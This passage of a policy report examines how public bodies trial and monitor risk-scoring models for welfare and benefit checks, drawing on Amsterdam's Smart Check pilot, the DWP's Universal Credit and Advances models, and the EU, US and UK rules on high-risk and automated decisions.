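If the reviewers work only from documents already on file, the trial does not affect applicants, but the reviewers may miss errors that an interview would uncover. A trial that hides the scores from staff also cannot show how staff behave when they see them. In the experiment with 259 clinicians, people missed more necessary treatments when the system withheld its prediction, which a silent trial would not have revealed. A second stage can test how staff behave by randomly assigning applications to teams that use the model and teams that do not.

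The office then has to launch the same system it tested. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot included a payroll check that the wider scheme dropped, so the pilot's results no longer applied.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

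Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model scores each feature separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what made a total score high. It used 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

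The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Its label was "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology for Lighthouse Reports' analysis, more than half of the training cases had this label. The caseworkers' process flagged only about 7% of people.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

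"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and the answer depends on which one a city chooses. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
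| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on their applications were more often correct. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. When groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation, removing the gap on one measure generally creates a gap on another. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, so these cases were very different from an ordinary week's applications.

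The city then reweighted the training records by nationality and label, which almost eliminated the gap by nationality on the city's chosen measure. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, although nobody had intended to change it. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

### What happened in the pilot

For about three months in mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged people with children more often,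 a bias the city had not checked for. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, and the training data make this plausible. If half of the training cases needed investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and the two sets did not otherwise differ, a live application scoring 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city would then have needed a threshold of 0.93 to flag only applications with at least an even chance. Running the model on a few weeks of new applications without acting on its flags would have shown that it flagged too many before anyone received a letter.

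A higher threshold might not have removed the new bias, whose cause is unclear. The reweighting may have overcorrected. Part of any gap in one set of cases is due to chance, and that part will be different in the next set. A developer who adjusts a model until the whole gap disappears has therefore also adjusted it to the chance part.

The gap in the pilot could have been partly chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 100 of those 800. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 122 wrong flags, but the true rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from 5% lower to 56% higher than the rate for men. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 of the men, the range would be 4% to 43% higher, and the gap would probably be real. Differences within smaller groups, such as women with a non-Western nationality, would be far less certain. Hans de Zwart, a digital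 rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about these combinations of traits.

Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, may reconcile these accounts. According to the entry, enforcement staff checked every application the model flagged, while other staff handled the rest and could still refer any of them for investigation. People therefore looked at every application, but nobody screened them independently of the model.

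The finding that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers thus rests on a comparison between the pilot and the caseworkers' earlier record. The applications may have changed in between, and staff who knew that the model had flagged a case may have been more likely to agree that it needed investigating. The city had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model did the same in the pilot, which might reflect the applications or the investigators' judgements more than the model. A trial with two separate assessments could have distinguished between these explanations.

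### Was the trial a success?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, describes it as an experiment to see whether the model would work. On this view the trial succeeded, because it ended the use of a weak model after three months, whereas Rotterdam used its fraud model for about four years. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve Smart Check. More testing made statistical sense, because 1,600 applications are too few to establish much about bias, but it could have been done without consequences for applicants.

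Others think the city should never have started. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee representing benefit recipients, asked the city to abandon the project in March 2022. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart objected to using past behaviour to judge what people will do, and asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were missing out on benefits. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of her colleagues thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

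After stopping the model, the city went back to the caseworkers' process, so the system was still biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so.

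The pilot partly supported the critics' concerns about bias, but their main objection would apply even to an accurate model. A trial can't resolve that objection, so a city has to settle it beforehand with the people affected and their elected representatives, while the project is still easy to stop.

### The Universal Credit test

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme that looks for mistakes in existing claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes four models that DWP was then developing. One of these, meant to help detect and correct fraud and error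 in Universal Credit claims, may be the model now on trial.

DWP had told an MP four weeks earlier that no such model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. The test is consistent with that answer because it only selects claims for review. But a reviewer who suspects fraud passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model's choice could lead indirectly to an investigation. The MP had asked how many claims such models had referred since 2023, what share of the referrals staff upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer on UK Parliament's website gives none of these figures.

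A review is a burden even when the claim is correct. Claimants must send evidence within two weeks and then have a telephone interview, and DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. A trial could collect similar accounts, since the share of reviews that find an error does not measure the burden on people whose claims were correct.

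DWP's published accuracy figures are for its Advances model, which does a different job. The headline figure is that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in a random sample. DWP built the sample by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If half the sample had been high-risk requests, its fraud rate would have been at least half that of flagged requests, so the ratio could not have exceeded two. DWP therefore presumably sampled the same fraction of each kind, or corrected for the difference.

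Existing reviews are a better benchmark for the new model. DWP chooses most claims with simple rules, and in 2024–25 reviewers found that 20% of the claims they examined were incorrect. DWP had expected 24%, the same share it found in that year's random sample. The rules may not be worse than chance, because DWP told the National Audit Office that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. Still, a model could raise the success rate from 20% to 24% and be no better than picking claims at random.

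A fair trial would divide reviews among claims chosen by the model, by the current rules and at random, and apply the same definition of error to all three groups. It would need about 1,100 reviews in each group to reliably distinguish a success rate of 25% from one of 20%. A contractor carried out nearly 155,000 reviews for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. At that price, the trial's 3,300 reviews would cost about £900,000, compared with the estimated £581 million the programme has saved.

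DWP could also start with claims it already examines. According to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, the department randomly selected about 12,900 claims across several benefits in 2024–25 to estimate fraud and error nationally, and asked claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details. If DWP stored the model's scores for the Universal Credit claims in such a sample before the reviews began, it could measure missed errors and false alarms without contacting extra claimants.

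### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes its trial can still get worse, so some random audits need to continue. DWP reviews some Universal Credit claims at random to check that no new types of error are appearing. Random checks also help explain a fall in precision, which can come from a lower base rate as well as a worse model. According to the NAO, overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in a year. If precision falls and the error rate in the random sample falls too, an office has less reason to blame the model.

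The office needs to check calibration separately for each group. Suppose the invented office flags 40 self-employed applicants in three months, with an average corrected score of 0.30. If the scores are well calibrated, reviewers should find about 12 errors, though chance variation would usually put the number anywhere from 6 to 18. If they find only four, the scores for this group are probably too high. The office receives only about five applications from foster carers in that time, too few for this check, so it would have to pool several years of results or have staff review every carer's application.

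DWP's fairness assessment of its Advances model shows why the criterion matters as much as the data. The department compares how often the model flags a group with how often those flags are right, and checks whether the two rates move in the same direction.

| Group, and who DWP compared it with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag is right | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
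| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness, with those who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |

DWP treats the result for couples as good because both numbers are below 1. But flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often as flags on single people, which suggests the model greatly overstates couples' risk. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its flags were about equally reliable for both groups, so it wrongly delayed a larger share of non-UK nationals. A monitoring plan should set a limit on the size of each gap, because two numbers can move in the same direction and still be far apart.

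The assessment leaves out most groups because DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of the claimants concerned. Age was the only one of the nine protected characteristics to meet this standard.

An office can count abstentions and overrides before it knows any outcomes, so changes in their rates can give an early warning. Suppose the invented office's model normally passes about 167 applications a month to staff. A rise to 250 would suggest that the applicants have changed, and would lengthen the queue. A fall to 80 could mean that the model has improved, or that it has become overconfident about a new kind of case. A fall in overrides could also mean that the model has improved, or that staff have stopped checking it, so it should prompt a blind recheck of some decisions.

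### A stopping rule

These checks protect applicants only if a bad result leads to action. People who have spent years on a model will find reasons to give it more time, so the office should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the model. DWP's Advances model is due for retraining if its performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, but the department's transparency record gives no numerical threshold for either. Amsterdam had named its criteria, lack of bias and better detection than caseworkers, but officials still disagreed about whether the results justified ending the project.

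The invented office might expect 166 flags every three months, about 45 of them correct. It could agree to suspend the model if reviewers find fewer than 30 errors among the flagged applications. A model still working as intended would fall below this limit by chance less than 1% of the time. If precision had fallen from 27% to 15%, the office would detect the drop within three months about five times in six. It could set similar limits on the number of flags, the number of errors found in random audits of unflagged applications, and the gap between expected and actual errors in each group.

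Frequent checks need stricter limits. A monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, and staff who see too many may start to ignore the rule. Cutting the monthly chance to about 0.4% keeps the yearly chance near 5%, but the office will then take longer to notice a moderate decline. More false alarms may be acceptable when a fault could cut off people's payments.

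The rule should also name who can suspend the model and what replaces it. The office has to keep enough trained caseworkers to screen applications without the model, or it can't follow the rule. If developers retrain the model to fix a fault, the new version can make different mistakes, as Smart Check did after reweighting. The new version should therefore go through a silent trial on new applications before the office uses it.

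## What the law requires of public bodies

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest rules on these safeguards. It will require public bodies and their suppliers to examine training data, measure accuracy and let staff overrule a model, but a July 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027. Until then, EU data protection law is the main protection against a faulty score. US federal agencies have had to follow minimum practices since April 2026. Britain relies on data protection law, equality law and published records.

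### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. They include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other listed uses include predicting reoffending, examining asylum claims, deciding school admissions, recruiting staff and triaging emergency patients.

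The list has gaps. The Act's preamble excludes administrative work by tax authorities from the law-enforcement entry, so a model that picks tax returns for audit is probably not high-risk. A model that ranks reports of child neglect, like the one in Allegheny County, doesn't clearly fit any entry. It is also arguable whether the list covers a model that only chooses which benefit claims to check, since the model doesn't reduce anyone's benefit but is meant to find claims that staff should reduce.

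Developers can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. Almost any risk score for an individual does that. The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so a scheme like HMRC's matching of travel records would probably fall outside it.

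### What the four main articles demand

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Providers must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which would have been useful when developers used health costs as a label for health needs. They must look for gaps and for harmful biases, especially where a model's outputs influence its future inputs, as when an office trains a new model on cases the previous one selected. The article does not warn against filtering out difficult cases, and a careless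 provider could mistake such filtering for removing errors.

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum. A related article requires the provider to test the system before use, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has chosen in advance.

Under Article 14, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, though the experiment with 259 clinicians suggested that awareness may not be enough. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

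Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national regulator. Each member state decides to what extent its regulator can fine public authorities.

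### The postponement

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

If a provider follows an official standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

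A system already in use on 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented office were in the EU and launched its model in November 2027, it could run the model for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements. The rule could also discourage repairs, because it does not specify whether retraining on corrected labels is a significant change.

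To check whether its model is overconfident about an ethnic or religious group, an office needs records of who belongs to that group, and data protection law restricts the use of such records. The amendment's new Article 4a already lets providers and deployers use them to find and correct bias if no other data would do, provided they limit access and delete the records afterwards. The article doesn't require deployers to check for bias, so an office that never does so doesn't breach it.

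### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Public bodies mostly need the last exception, and the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

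In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited an office's ability to avoid the article by having a person approve every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it explained only the general method, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

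The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was produced. The court left the German judges to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

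The case concerned two companies, but the reasoning could also apply to a benefits office that buys scores from a contractor or another agency. Whether it does would depend largely on how staff use the scores. If caseworkers stop payments in nearly every case above a threshold, the score looks like the decision. A high score that leads only to a phone call may affect the claimant too little for Article 22 to apply. The court did not say how often staff must follow a score before their reliance on it counts as strong, so an office would need records of how often its staff depart from the score, and why.

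The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people must get an intelligible account of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

### The American memorandum

The White House budget office set the US rules in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21 (Executive Office of the President, *Memo 25-21* (2025)). They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide who gets federal benefits, detect fraud against government services, diagnose patients or assess the risk that someone will reoffend. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees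 every decision.

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan for risks, in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the costs, the quality of the data and the possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
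3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in the data or the setting.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. A trial that affects real applicants, like Amsterdam's, could therefore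 go ahead without following all seven practices.

M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, excluding the intelligence services, so it does not directly bind a state that checks food stamp applications or a county that scores reports of child abuse. It is also easier to change than a statute, and it replaced a memo from the Biden administration. The 2023 draft of that earlier memo called for tests in real-world conditions and representative datasets, according to Washington Technology's *On the heels of Biden's executive order, agencies get White House directive* (2023). M-25-21 encourages real-world testing of purchased systems but does not require it. It also encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, which would be a kind of leakage described earlier.

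Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, up from about 2,133 the year before (ExecutiveGov, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*). They classed 445 as high-impact, about one in eight, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those, according to GovExec (2026). Agencies are hard to compare because they report their uses differently.

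When the deadline passed, journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done (FedScoop, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Several, including Veterans Affairs and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those behind. Reclassifying a use can be correct, but it removes the duty to follow the seven practices. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). The classification depends largely on whether a score is "a principal basis" for the decision or just one input, a question close to the one in the SCHUFA case.

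### Britain's two sets of rules

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They generally allow solely automated decisions with significant effects, which the old version prohibited with some exceptions. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many disability claims.

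A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it. DWP hides the risk rating from staff, which would make it harder to argue that staff rely on the score when they approve or refuse an advance. However, the score still determines whose payment waits for a review.

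The DWP record quoted earlier follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments, and some of the public bodies they oversee, must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool's purpose, data, performance, risks and human oversight. This requirement is government policy, not legislation, and it does not apply to local councils. Departments can also withhold details that might help fraudsters, which allowed DWP to redact parts of its record.

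Equality law partly fills the gap on data. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty on public bodies to consider equality in its use of facial recognition, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. A public body that buys a risk model without checking it for such bias could lose a case on the same ground.

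### The regimes compared

| | European Union | US federal agencies | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone examine data flaws? | Yes, in detail, from December 2027 | Yes, in the impact assessment | Only indirectly, mainly through equality and data protection law |
| Must tests take place under real conditions? | No. Testing is compulsory, but a live trial is optional | No. Tests must reflect expected real-world results | No specific duty |
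| Must a person be able to overrule the model? | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Suitable oversight, plus human review "when appropriate" | Yes, for solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| Must the office tell affected people? | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027; already for solely automated decisions | Not individually under the memo, though agencies publish lists of uses | Yes, for solely automated decisions; central government also publishes records |

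None of these rules explicitly requires calibration or abstention. The EU's "probabilistic thresholds" could include a limit on calibration error, but the provider chooses the metric. The American fail-safe could be a rule that sends uncertain cases to staff, though the memo does not specify one. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model like the Brazilian referral model would have to declare the model's accuracy, but no article expressly requires the provider to compare that accuracy with the model's much higher confidence.

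### Precise duties or flexible ones

When the law sets a precise duty, such as a maximum gap between scores and outcomes, regulators can check compliance and vendors know what they must deliver. Agencies also have less freedom to decide that their own safeguards are adequate. The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as more flexible and agency-driven than its predecessor. The Federation had previously found that adding AI guidance to ordinary procurement rules can leave agencies and vendors unsure when to carry out risk assessments.

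But a precise rule can set a limit on the wrong measure. A limit of 0.05 on expected calibration error would have approved the invented office's first model, despite its inflated scores for the people it flagged. Precise rules also take time to write, as the missing European standards show. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only provides more time. Staffing is a further obstacle, because a stricter duty of oversight would not supply the people needed to carry it out. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

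A law could specify what an office must measure without fixing the result. It could require every office to report the number of errors the scores predicted and the number reviewers found, for flagged cases and for each large group, using unfiltered cases. The office would still choose its own model and threshold, but would have to defend them in public. This requirement would have exposed the gap in the referral model. It would work less well for groups as small as the foster carers, and offices would need money for random audits.
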